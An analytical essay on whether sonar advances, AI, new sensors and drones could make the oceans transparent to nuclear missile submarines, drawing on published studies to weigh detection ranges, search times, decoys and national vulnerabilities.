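For every decibel that engineers remove from a submarine's noise, the sound can lose one decibel less on its way to the searcher and still be detected. Making the submarine 10 decibels quieter cuts the detection range to about a third if sound spreads spherically, and to a tenth if it spreads cylindrically.

Submarines have become much quieter since the 1970s. Gilli and colleagues collected public estimates that put Soviet nuclear submarines of the 1970s at 150 to 170 decibels and Russian ones of the 2010s at about 110, though they warn that the estimates may be inaccurate. Even the smallest drop in that range, 40 decibels, cuts the sound power to one ten-thousandth. Designers achieved such cuts by mounting machinery so that its vibrations do not reach the hull, reshaping propellers and coating hulls. Designers have few large gains left to make, and once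 a submarine is quieter than the sea around it, further quieting matters less.

More background noise makes a submarine harder to hear, just as quieting the submarine does. Stefanick reports that noise in the Barents Sea north of Russia has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has grown. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. He notes that such local variations can reduce passive detection range more than decades of quieting did.

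Submarines are also easier to detect when they move fast. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sonars could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage into the Pacific. A ship towing a hydrophone array could hear a fast submarine at 3 to 49 kilometres and a slow one at 1 to 6. A large array on the seabed could hear a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres and a slow one at 5 to 63. A missile submarine on patrol has little reason to hurry, but an attack submarine trying to catch up with it may have to.

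In February 2009 the British missile submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French missile submarine *Le Triomphant* collided underwater in the Atlantic. The Irish Times' *Two nuclear armed subs collide in Atlantic* quotes the head of the Royal Navy saying they touched "at very low speeds", and reports that both were badly damaged. France at first announced its submarine had hit a submerged object, perhaps a shipping container, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nuclear subs collided in Atlantic this month* (2009). Missile submarines on patrol use only passive sonar, and two very quiet ones can evidently come within metres of each other without either moving away.

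Neither boat was hunting the other, so the accident is weaker evidence of what a dedicated hunter could do. A 1992 collision off Murmansk is more relevant because the American *Baton Rouge* and the Russian Sierra-class boat it collided with were both attack submarines, built to find other submarines.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A sonar operator or software has to classify each faint sound as a submarine or noise. Lowering the threshold for classifying a sound as a submarine catches more submarines but also raises more false alarms.

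Suppose the software makes a million such decisions an hour, covering every direction and frequency. Even if it mistakes noise for a submarine only once in 100,000 decisions, it will report ten false contacts an hour. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold, assuming that noise follows a bell curve and that the submarine's signal is strong enough for the sonar to detect it half the time at the original threshold.

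| False alarms per decision | False contacts per hour | Chance of catching the submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 17% |

If each false contact takes half an hour to check, ten per hour of searching add five hours of checking, so the search takes six times as long. A setting that produced one false contact every ten hours would barely slow the search, but the sonar would miss this submarine five times out of six. Better sensors and software can improve the whole table, but they can't remove the trade-off between false contacts and missed submarines, which gets worse as the signal gets fainter.

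### Searching an ocean at random

If a submarine stayed still, a searcher could cover the area in parallel strips, like mowing a lawn, and be sure of passing it. A moving submarine can slip into a strip that the searcher has already covered. Analysts therefore treat the search as random and use this formula for the chance of finding it:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

W is the width of the path each searcher sweeps, v is the searcher's speed, t is the time spent searching and A is the total area. Each searcher sweeps an area of Wvt, and the areas swept by several searchers add up. Nearly all of the water is new at first, but searchers increasingly cover water that has already been searched, so the chance of success rises ever more slowly and never reaches 100%.

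One hundred searchers, each sweeping a path 20 kilometres wide at 10 kilometres an hour, would cover 480,000 square kilometres in a day. This is a very large force, since the United States had only 50 attack submarines in 2022.

| Area | Chance of finding a given boat in 24 hours | Chance of finding all of five boats | Time for a 95% chance of finding a given boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million km² | 38% | 0.8% | about 6 days |
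| 10 million km² | 5% | about 1 in 4 million | about 62 days |

These figures assume that every searcher detects every submarine within 10 kilometres and never raises a false alarm. A lone searcher in the smaller area would pass within range of a given boat about once every 5,000 hours, so at ten false alarms an hour, it would have to sort through about 50,000 false alarms for each real contact with that boat.

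Stefanick considers a more realistic campaign in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. He assumes that the attacker knows which fifth of the area each boat is in, that its sonar works perfectly out to 10 kilometres, and that nobody interferes with the search. Even with these advantages, the attacker would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any particular boat, and would have a 77% chance of finding all five in that time. After 60 days, its chance of finding all five would be only about 10%.

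The defender can also search for the attack submarines that are hunting its own submarines. If its seabed sensors detect attack submarines three times as often as those submarines detect their targets, the defender has a 75% chance of making the first detection. It can improve those odds by adding sensors, which are cheaper than attack submarines.

However, submarines probably do not spread out at random. Suppose two boats wandered through a million square kilometres of ocean at 10 kilometres an hour, and passing within 100 metres counted as a collision. They would collide about once every 57 years if they always kept to the same depth, and more like once in several centuries if their depths varied. The 2009 collision may have been extraordinary bad luck, but the British and French navies may also have picked the same good hiding place. An attacker who could predict such choices would have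 much less ocean to search.

### From first contact to attack

Once sonar detects something, the attacker has to identify it. A submarine's machinery gives off a recognisable pattern of frequencies, but the higher ones, which carry many of the details that distinguish one vessel from another, fade quickly in shallow water. The defender can exploit this with a cheap decoy, such as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine.

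Passive sonar then gives the direction of the sound but not a reliable distance. To work out the distance, the attacker has to take bearings from two places, either by manoeuvring or by using a second sensor. It has to keep doing this because, as with a missile truck, any position soon goes out of date. After six hours without contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres.

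An attack submarine can avoid the gaps by trailing its target, which means following it closely. American submarines trailed Soviet ones in the Cold War, when they were quieter than their targets and fast enough to manoeuvre for new bearings on them without being heard. Stefanick thinks that covert trailing is unreliable over long periods without those advantages, and that the United States is very unlikely to regain its old lead in quietness over Russia or China. The missile submarine can also lead its pursuer past its own side's sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". The best chance to start a trail is when the submarine leaves port, because the attacker doesn't have to search for it, but the defender knows this and can concentrate its patrols there.

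Another option is to track submarines from a distance by linking separate detections. The software has to decide which detections belong to the same vessel, and a few false alarms along a plausible path can look like a moving submarine. These false tracks multiply quickly. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. This limits what AI could do with poor data, although that density varies between systems, and better sensors could keep false alarms below it.

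Underwater drones could in principle take turns trailing a submarine. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call for a replacement from up to 10 kilometres away, which he considers optimistic because a louder call would reveal the drone. Covering 10 million square kilometres with drones 10 kilometres apart would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. The number depends on how far the drones can communicate covertly, so longer-lasting batteries would not reduce it. His estimate may be somewhat high, since an attacker who knew where the submarine was could move drones ahead of it instead of covering the whole area. Those drones would have to be fast, quiet and well coordinated, and coordinating them would also require covert communication.

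For a disarming strike, the attacker must track every boat at once. In Stefanick's campaign, the attacker has a 77% chance of finding all five boats within 180 days, but the chance of being able to destroy them together is lower, because an attack submarine that found its target in the first month might have to trail it for another five. An attacker that holds each of ten independent trails 90% of the time holds all ten at once only 35% of the time.

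An attacker could wait for one of those moments, so even imperfect trailing would be dangerous if it continued through peacetime. But headquarters would have to know that every trail was intact, so the pursuers would have to report in without revealing themselves. The pursuers would also have to receive the order to fire at nearly the same time, through water that blocks most radio. If one attacked early, a surviving missile submarine that learned of the attack might launch before the other pursuers could strike.

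### Tagging a submarine in port

An attacker could avoid most of these problems by attaching a tracking device to the submarine before it sails. The device might send a signal continuously, at intervals or only in reply to a coded pulse.

Stefanick considers this very unlikely to work, because the defender could also detect any acoustic or laser signal strong enough for the attacker to pick up. The defender controls the port too, so it can watch the submarine from the dock to the open sea and send underwater robots to inspect the hull.

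A tag that stayed silent until it received a coded pulse would be harder to notice, but the attacker would have to get close enough to trigger it. If that meant coming within 20 kilometres, the attacker would still have to search for the submarine, though the tag would make the search easier. An agent in a shipyard might hide a tag where a hull inspection would miss it, perhaps on every boat in the fleet. That would be a serious intelligence failure, but the tags would still have to make a detectable noise to be useful.

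### How ocean warming changes detection ranges

Most forecasts about submarine detection assume that the sea will stay the same. Gilli and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating how sound travels in the conditions of 1970–1999 and in those projected for 2070–2099. They used each period's average temperatures and salinity in six deep-water areas of the North Atlantic and western Pacific. The table gives some of their results for a passive sonar that can tolerate 80 decibels of loss.

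| Area | Submarine depth | Maximum range, 1970–1999 | Maximum range, 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Sea of Japan | 100 m | 10 km | about 45 km |

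In the Philippine Sea, ranges that were already short fell by 20–30%, for example from 10 kilometres to 7. Ranges did not change significantly in the South China Sea or off Tenerife. Active sonar also lost range in most of the cases examined, with the largest losses beyond the Bay of Biscay.

The sea warms from the top, which bends sound more steeply downwards and away from sonars near the surface. In some places, warming also strengthens a shallow channel that traps sound, so a submarine at 100 metres can become easier to detect while one at 200 metres becomes harder. A crew that knew this would go deeper, but would be more exposed whenever it had to come up to communicate. Noisy submarines that can't dive deep, such as North Korea's, would have less choice of depth.

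If detection range falls from 60 to 20 kilometres, each searcher sweeps a path a third as wide, so a random search takes three times as long. Such a large drop is far from certain, because Gilli and colleagues used a worst-case scenario for greenhouse gas emissions and held submarine noise, background noise and sonar technology constant. The later period in their study also begins more than 40 years from now, well beyond the 20 years that Stefanick's forecast mainly covers.

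## Can AI and new sensors make the oceans transparent?

Missile submarines are hard to find because they are quiet and the ocean is large. Forecasts that the oceans will become transparent depend on AI, new sensors and large fleets of drones overcoming both problems. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Australian National University, concluded that transparency was at least likely by the 2050s. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, thinks it could happen by the 2030s.

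Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, disagrees with both. He surveyed the sensing technologies most often discussed in this debate and estimated, to within roughly a factor of ten, how much each could help. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar would help. He calls that gain evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

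In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of a talk at MIT, Sanchez rejects quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors because they do not address the problems that currently limit detection. He also rejects lasers and space-based sensors, which would need advances far beyond anything he considers plausible. His judgement of AI relies on unclassified research, so he can't rule out a secret system that works much better.

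### AI and passive sonar

AI may help sonar pick a submarine's sound out of the noise more reliably. If the noise were perfectly random and a navy knew its statistics exactly, there would be a best possible test for any given signal, and no neural network could beat it. AI can improve on existing sonar only because the real sea doesn't meet these conditions. Ships, animals and weather all add noise, and a submarine's sound reaches the hydrophones by several routes.

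How much AI helps matters more than whether it helps at all. The table shows how Stefanick's 180-day search for five missile submarines would change if AI let the sonar detect fainter sounds, assuming sound spreads equally in all directions.

| Improvement from AI | Detection range | Time for a 95% chance of finding a given boat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 180 days |
| 3 dB | 14 km | 127 days |
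| 6 dB | 20 km | 90 days |
| 10 dB | 32 km | 57 days |
| 20 dB | 100 km | 18 days |

An extra 3 to 6 decibels would be useful to any navy, but its search would still take months. A 20-decibel gain would be nearly revolutionary, even though it would reverse only about half of the quieting Russian submarines have achieved since the 1970s. The same gains would extend detection range further in shallow water, where the surface and seabed confine the sound.

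Published AI detectors can achieve very high scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, combined sonar processing with a language model that writes a short report on each recording. They simulated a ten-metre-wide ring of 32 hydrophones making two-minute recordings of a source 3 to 25 kilometres away. In the hardest cases, the noise was a thousand times as powerful as the target's sound. The system detected the target in all 1,440 recordings that contained one and raised no false alarms in the 288 that did not.

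Ordinary processing could recover much of such a signal. Combining 32 hydrophones can reduce random noise by up to 15 decibels. Dividing the 1,000-hertz band into half-hertz slices leaves each slice with 33 decibels less noise than the whole band. A machine's steady hum falls within one slice, so it can stand out even when the total noise is far more powerful. Li and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional detector, so their experiment doesn't show how much the AI added.

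Their test also closely resembled the training. Both used the same simulated stretch of sea, in which sound travelled at a constant speed, and the same 96 target positions. Those positions lay in only 24 directions, 15 degrees apart. The system gave the right direction 1,420 times and was exactly 15 degrees out the other 20 times, which suggests it had learned to choose from 24 possible answers. Its distance estimates were wrong by 8.8 kilometres on average, whereas guessing 7.5 kilometres every time would have been wrong by an average of 6.8.

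The absence of false alarms in 288 recordings doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a large network. A system with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per recording would still have about a 24% chance of producing none in 288 recordings. At that rate, a thousand such arrays, each making 30 recordings an hour, would produce about 150 false alarms an hour. The real rate may be far lower, but showing that would take a much longer test. Li and colleagues leave tests with recordings of real targets to future work.

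### Why AI has few submarines to learn from

Machine learning usually needs many examples. The United States, Russia and China have 33 missile submarines between them, of only a few designs, and all three navies work hard to stop anyone recording them. Developers can use photographs from military parades to train a model to recognise missile trucks, but there are no published recordings of missile submarines on patrol.

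A rival navy's recordings of submarines are likely to be unrepresentative. Most will be of submarines that were leaving port, moving fast or suffering from a mechanical fault, because those are the easiest to hear. A detector trained on these recordings may improve mainly at finding submarines that were already easy to detect.

The sea also changes the sound before it reaches the hydrophones. Stefanick cites measurements near the Chinese island of Hainan in which a small change in direction altered the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in power. A detector may therefore need recordings of the same submarine in many places, seasons and directions.

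*Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2025) suggests two common substitutes for real data, simulation and transfer learning. Transfer learning means training a network on plentiful data and then adapting it with a small amount of the scarce kind. Both methods help, but a simulated submarine contains only the features its programmers thought to include.

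A third approach is to teach a network what a stretch of sea normally sounds like, so that it can flag anything unusual. This requires no recordings of submarines. It should work best for a fixed sensor that has listened to one place for years. But a whale, a fishing boat with a new engine or a decoy may also sound unusual, so false alarms are likely to be a serious problem.

Specialists disagree about how much knowledge of the ocean a neural network needs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025) says deep learning relies very little on prior knowledge of the environment. Stefanick concludes from other reviews that the most successful systems combine neural networks with ocean physics and conventional signal processing. He adds that published detectors still perform worse as the signal gets fainter, and that no one has comprehensively analyzed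 how they perform when the noise or the way sound travels changes. His view fits Li and colleagues' results more easily, since their network was tested only in seas it had trained on.

Navies are better placed than universities because they have classified recordings going back to the Cold War. But many of those recordings are of submarines much noisier than today's, and a submarine's sound can change after a refit.

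### Magnetic detection

A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Navies have used magnetometers to look for this distortion since the Second World War, usually from low-flying aircraft. Quantum magnetometers measure how a magnetic field shifts the energy levels of atoms or electrons, and some are extremely sensitive. Stupples writes that they could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away.

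The distortion is hard to detect from far away because it weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. The table uses an estimate of a nuclear submarine's magnetic strength from Coy's MIT undergraduate thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2025). It compares the distortion with the random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla that remained in one airborne experiment after researchers had filtered the data. The Earth's field is roughly 50,000 nanotesla.

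| Distance from submarine | Distortion | Compared with remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.2 nT | 20 times as large |
| 2 km | 0.025 nT | 2.5 times as large |
| 5 km | 0.0016 nT | a sixth as large |
| 10 km | 0.0002 nT | a fiftieth as large |
| 20 km | 0.000025 nT | a four-hundredth as large |

By this estimate, the distortion becomes weaker than the noise at about 2.7 kilometres. A better magnetometer doesn't solve this, because it also measures the noise more precisely. One detector for American anti-submarine helicopters already uses quantum effects, and its manufacturer claims a range of 1.2 kilometres. Making it ten times as sensitive would little more than double its range, even without noise.

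Coy puts the upper limit on the detection range of foreseeable magnetic sensors at about 10 kilometres. To reach that range, software would have to remove about 98% of the noise that remained in the airborne experiment, and he thinks machine learning may help. AI may therefore do more for magnetic detection than new quantum sensors will.

Even a 10-kilometre range would not make the oceans transparent. Coy cites an estimate that covering all of them would take about a million floating detectors. Covering only a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take about 32,000 detectors with a 10-kilometre range, or more than 400,000 with a 2.7-kilometre range. Navies already demagnetise their submarines, and they could weaken the magnetic signal further by fitting coils that cancel more of it or by building hulls from less magnetic metal, as the Soviet Union did with titanium.

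A submarine's electric and gravitational fields are no more promising for detection than its magnetic field. Stefanick reports that the electric field disappears into natural noise within tens of metres, and he sees no advantage in measuring gravity instead of magnetism.

### Satellite radar and submarine wakes

A moving submarine disturbs the water around it, and some of the disturbance may reach the surface. Synthetic aperture radar can detect small changes in surface roughness, although it can't see through seawater.

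The ordinary waves behind a submarine shrink rapidly with depth, by a factor of roughly exp(−gd/v²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the submarine's depth and v is its speed. At a depth of 50 metres and a speed of 40 kilometres an hour, about 2% of the wave height is left. At 20 kilometres an hour, only about a ten-millionth is left, and at 10 the waves are too small to measure.

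A submarine's wake mixes layers of water that differ in temperature and salt content, and it can set off slow waves along the boundaries between layers. These effects sometimes reach the surface well behind the submarine.

American and Soviet scientists began studying these effects in the 1970s. In a 2017 Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the wake of a submerged object was sometimes recognisable in a radar image, but the chance of detecting it fell sharply if the object was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. Satellite radar might therefore detect an attack submarine moving fast in shallow water but miss the missile submarines, which matter most for deterrence.

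AI might recognise fainter wakes than a human analyst can, but it would also have to reject similar patterns made by surface ships and natural waves. Stefanick knows of no evidence that a radar satellite can detect slow, deep submarines reliably with few false alarms.

### Lasers

A laser sensor, or lidar, sends a pulse of light into the water and looks for light that comes back from a submarine. Light weakens exponentially in water, which is much harsher than the cube law for magnetism. Suppose the water is fairly clear and the light loses half its strength every 15 metres. The loss on the way down and back up would then be:

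| Depth of submarine | Light remaining after the round trip |
|---|---|
| 50 m | about 1 part in 100 |
| 100 m | about 1 part in 10,000 |
| 200 m | about 1 part in 100 million |
| 500 m | about 1 part in 10²⁰ |

In this example, a laser 10,000 times as powerful would reach only 100 metres deeper. Bradbury and colleagues mention a Chinese project to develop a satellite laser that could pinpoint submarines as deep as 500 metres. A one-joule pulse of green light contains about 3 × 10¹⁸ photons, so on average fewer than one would survive the trip to that depth and back. Even in much clearer water, hardly any of the surviving light would travel towards the satellite.

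Searching to shallower depths is easier but still demanding. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead. That requires a 2-kilowatt laser, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. With tracks 100 metres apart, one satellite would need more than five months to cover a 10-million-square-kilometre patrol area once, even if it spent all its time over that area. Covering the area every hour would take about 4,000 times as much laser power, spread across a fleet of satellites.

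Cloud also blocks the light, and it covers 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average. Guanlan, a Chinese satellite mission that would use lidar to study the upper ocean, caused alarm because its scientists described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". They mainly wanted to measure things like plankton and water clarity, which, unlike tracking submarines, doesn't require the satellite to return every hour or sample every patch of water.

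### Seabed sensors and underwater drones

Placing many sensors in the water avoids the problem of looking through it from above. Seabed hydrophones need power and a way to send back data, so they usually depend on cables.

Stupples points to distributed acoustic sensing, which turns the optical fibres in ordinary internet cables into vibration sensors. A device at one end sends light down the fibre and measures tiny changes in the light when sound stretches the fibre. In principle, one cable could detect sound across an entire ocean.

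A 6,000-kilometre cable that could detect submarines up to 10 kilometres away on either side would cover 120,000 square kilometres, or about 1% of a 10-million-square-kilometre patrol area. It would be more useful as a tripwire for submarines that have to cross it. Many missile submarines don't have to, and because cable routes are generally public, a crew that must cross one can do so slowly.

Drones can go where there are no cables. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, argues that mobile, active sensors are making submarines increasingly vulnerable. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether navies can afford to keep submarines ahead of such fast-changing technology.

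Energy is the main limit on underwater drones. Stefanick describes a Chinese naval study of a large drone with an improved hydrogen-oxygen power source. It could run for about 30 hours at 19 kilometres an hour, covering 560 kilometres, or for about 12 days at half that speed, covering about 2,780 kilometres. A missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Diesel engines would give a drone more range but are noisy. A small reactor would need the same quieting as a submarine's, which would make the drone large and expensive.

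Surface drones have fewer problems with energy and communication. Stupples reports that the US Navy's *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed ship, has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human help. This demonstrates that a drone can follow a submarine, but finding one in the first place is harder.

Much of the scepticism about drones overlooks the possibility that a surface drone such as *Sea Hunter* could follow a submarine openly, sending out sonar pulses all the time. Stefanick's calculations, for example, assume that the drone has to hide from the submarine. The submarine's crew would know about the drone but might struggle to lose it, and sinking it in peacetime could cause a crisis.

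However, open trailing would give the defender plenty of warning. The defender could send ships to block the drones, use decoys to lure them away, or sink them once war looked likely. Destroying an uncrewed vessel is much less escalatory than killing a crew. An attacker planning a disarming strike would also need a drone behind every missile submarine at the same time, and the defender would notice long before they were all in place. I therefore expect open trailing to be more useful for harassment than for a surprise attack.

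### Combining many weak signals

Stupples mainly argues that AI can combine data from sensors that are individually unreliable. A faint sound may be weak evidence of a submarine by itself but much stronger evidence if a magnetometer or a satellite detects something in the same place.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a patch of sea contains a missile submarine, and each sensor is 50 times as likely to raise an alarm over a submarine as over empty water. One alarm increases the chance to about 1 in 2,000. A second, independent alarm increases it to about 1 in 40, and a third makes it slightly better than even.

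Combining sensors helps only if they are close enough to detect the same submarine. A magnetometer with a 1.2-kilometre range covers only about 1.4% of the area that a sonar with a 10-kilometre range does, so something has to carry the magnetometer to the right place after the sonar picks up a sound. Patrol aircraft already do this, using magnetometers to check contacts that hydrophones have found. If radar and lidar can't detect a deep submarine at all, including them adds only false alarms.

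The sensors' false alarms may not be independent either. A surface ship is noisy and magnetic and leaves a wake, so it could set off three types of sensor at once. AI can rule out ships that satellites can see, but an underwater decoy is harder to rule out.

Transmitting the data is another problem. Stefanick explains that a network can find fainter targets if it combines its sensors' raw recordings than if each sensor detects targets separately. But raw recordings contain far more data, which is very hard to send underwater without cables. AI on board each sensor could compress the recordings, but this would lose some of the detail that makes them worth sharing.

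Stupples also expects algorithms to learn how submarines behave and predict where they will go. Such predictions could be more dangerous than slightly better sonar, because halving the search area halves the search time. Navies can respond by choosing patrol routes at random. As with sonar, the attacker would also have few past patrols to learn from.

### What China and other countries have built

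China has the most ambitious public plan for an ocean-wide sensor network. Bradbury and colleagues mentioned its Transparent Ocean programme in 2020, and Graham and Singer described it in October 2025 in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, published by the news site Defense One. Many later accounts, including one in National Security Journal, repeat their description, so the number of articles does not show how much evidence there is.

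Graham and Singer describe five layers:

| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Ocean Star Cluster | Satellites |
| Air-Sea Interface | Smart buoys, wave-powered gliders and uncrewed surface vessels that relay data |
| Starry Deep Sea | Floats, gliders and underwater drones |
| Undersea Perspective | Seabed observatories and cabled hubs |
| Deep Blue Brain | Computing that combines and manages the data |

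Graham and Singer's main evidence that parts of the system work is a Chinese-Russian exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025. The two navies linked their communications and shared information about sea conditions and the positions of ships and aircraft in real time. This is useful, but doing it in a joint drill near a Russian port is far easier than finding an American missile submarine in the open Pacific. Graham and Singer call the network mature, yet also write that China "plans to spread" it across several seas, which suggests that much of it is not yet in place.

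Stefanick reports that China completed a shore-based fibre-optic hydrophone array in 2010 and has been installing sensors near Hainan and the port of Qingdao. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a seabed network in the East and South China Seas costing 2 billion yuan, or about $290 million. Its official purpose was research, but USNI Blog's *No transparent ocean quite yet* (2017) quotes an analyst who thought it could be a cover for sensors to detect submarines. The American radar satellites proposed in 2007 would have cost more than 100 times as much as the network.

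China's investment is still serious. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) calls the country's undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Asia Times suggests that the sensors are partly meant to protect China's own missile submarines. American missile submarines have little reason to go near the sensors, because their missiles have a range of about 12,000 kilometres.

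Other countries have similar projects, at various stages:

| Country | Deployed or tested at sea | Announced or experimental |
|---|---|---|
| China | Hydrophone array finished in 2010; sensors near Hainan and Qingdao; data-sharing drill in 2025 | Seabed network announced in 2017; complete five-layer Transparent Ocean network |
| Russia | Second of a series of seabed sonars, placed up to 160 km offshore in 2016 | At least four sonars of this type in total; decoy drones |
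| United States | Long seabed hydrophone arrays; *Sea Hunter* trials | Larger fleets of uncrewed vessels |
| Norway | Sensor network in the Norwegian Sea | |
| United Kingdom | | Cetus underwater drone project; experimental uncrewed fleet at Portsmouth |

Undersea sensor networks can be vulnerable to disruption. In 2021 an unidentified person or object cut cables in Norway's network, and Stefanick notes that Russia has developed specialised equipment for disrupting such systems. An attacker planning a disarming strike could lose its sensors during the crisis when it needed them.

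### Fooling an AI detector

To protect its submarines, a navy can add noise to the sea, send out decoys or try to corrupt what an opponent's AI learns. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat-V that imitates a submarine and lays a false trail. Rubin gives its range as 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works or whether it is in service.

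Decoys can cause trouble even for a very good classifier. Suppose an attacker is tracking five real missile submarines and 50 decoys, and its software identifies each one correctly 95% of the time. The software has a 23% chance of dismissing at least one real submarine as a decoy. The attacker could avoid this risk by attacking everything, but it would then have to keep track of 55 objects instead of five.

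Learned detectors also have their own weaknesses. A neural network relies on whatever features best separated the examples in its training data, and its designers may not know which features those were. A navy could let its submarines produce a faint, distinctive tone in peacetime and turn it off before a war. An opponent's detector might come to depend on the tone, score very well for years and then fail in wartime. The navy could also broadcast false submarine sounds so that its opponent trained the detector on them.

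Another trick is to design a sound that pushes a neural network towards the wrong answer, much as researchers fool image classifiers by changing a few pixels. This is harder underwater because the sea distorts the sound, and the defender would have to guess how its opponent's secret detector worked.

Li and colleagues designed their system to list the frequencies behind each detection, which could help an operator spot a false cue. However, it found only 44% of the frequencies present, and about a third of those it listed were wrong, so an operator who relied on the list to check the AI's detections could easily be misled.

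An attacker's best answer to decoys is to use several types of sensor. A small drone can play a recording of a submarine, but it has trouble imitating the sonar echo and magnetic field of a steel hull 170 metres long. The attacker therefore has a much better chance of telling a decoy from a submarine at close range than at long range, where it has only a faint sound to go on.

Space sensors can also be deceived. Stefanick thinks a fairly weak light at the surface, pointed at the satellite, could create false targets or drown out the real signal, because so little laser light returns from deep water. Faking a radar image is harder, since the jammer needs to know the satellite's position very accurately.

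Generative AI could make these false signals more convincing. Stefanick mentions two RAND researchers who suggested that deception might be AI's "killer app" in warfare. He expects a smaller change at sea because playing a recording of a real submarine already works quite well.

### The Australian forecast for the 2050s

Bradbury and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from Sanchez partly because they asked whether fields such as computing, batteries, underwater communication and ocean modelling would advance enough by the 2050s to support a dense network of sensors throughout the sea. They did not calculate how far away today's sensors could detect a submarine.

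Their forecast came from a two-day workshop in 2019. The group listed factors, gave each a starting probability of 50%, and judged how strongly one would affect another. They usually assigned a 90% influence on the next step to a field that was advancing quickly and 75% to one advancing steadily. They then added opinions from a selection of scientific papers and used software to combine everything into an overall likelihood.

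The method makes the assumptions easy to see. The group judged that if a state built the sensor network, the oceans would have a 90% chance of becoming transparent. If methods of hiding submarines advanced enough to avoid detection, it put the chance that the oceans would stay opaque at only 75%. The conclusion that detection will overcome concealment therefore depends a good deal on these estimates. Williams, a member of the group, calls the model inherently subjective in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* and expects to revise it as evidence arrives.

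They also define transparency as sensors being able to detect large objects in the water. To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would still have to identify the missile submarines, track all of them and destroy them at nearly the same moment.

The study's strongest argument is that submarines entering service in the 2030s will still be on patrol in the 2050s, when they may face sensors that nobody has thought of yet and that Sanchez's survey could not include. But an unknown discovery could just as easily help submarines to hide. The possibility of new sensors gives navies good reason to keep testing their assumptions, but it is weak evidence that the oceans will become transparent.

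## Whose submarines are most exposed, and why?

*Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall, 2018) treats ocean transparency as a matter of degree that changes over time. Transparency also differs from fleet to fleet, so a new sensor would expose some countries' submarines more than others. A quiet submarine that sails straight into deep ocean is much harder to find than a louder one that has to pass through a strait an opponent is watching.

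| State | Missile submarines (usually at sea) | Noise | Access to open ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 (8 to 10) | Probably the quietest in the world | Direct, to the Atlantic and Pacific |
| Russia | 13 (uncertain) | Newest boats close to American ones | Direct from Kamchatka; past Norway and Iceland from the Arctic |
| China | 6 (about 1) | Louder, but improving | Through straits between islands, several of them held by US allies |
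| France | 4 (at least 1) | Very quiet, but no reliable public figures | Direct, from Brittany |
| United Kingdom | 4 (1) | Very quiet, but no reliable public figures | Short passage from western Scotland |
| India | 3 (1, occasionally) | Little public evidence | Direct, into the Bay of Bengal |

American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick points out that an attacker would therefore fail at the first step, finding them, and that the US Navy does not need to assign other ships to protect its missile submarines.

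Russia's newest class, the Borei, may be nearly as quiet as American submarines. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that it would be slightly noisier than the Severodvinsk attack submarine, which an American general described in 2021 as "nearly on par" with American boats. Russia's Arctic bases are a bigger weakness than noise. Since Finland joined NATO, the most sensitive of them have been within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory.

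The evidence on China's Jin class conflicts. The 2009 American assessment rated it easier to detect than Russia's Akula, an attack submarine from the 1980s. Chinese sources rate it as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, which is comparable to the Akula, and judge later versions of the Jin to be quieter. A retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

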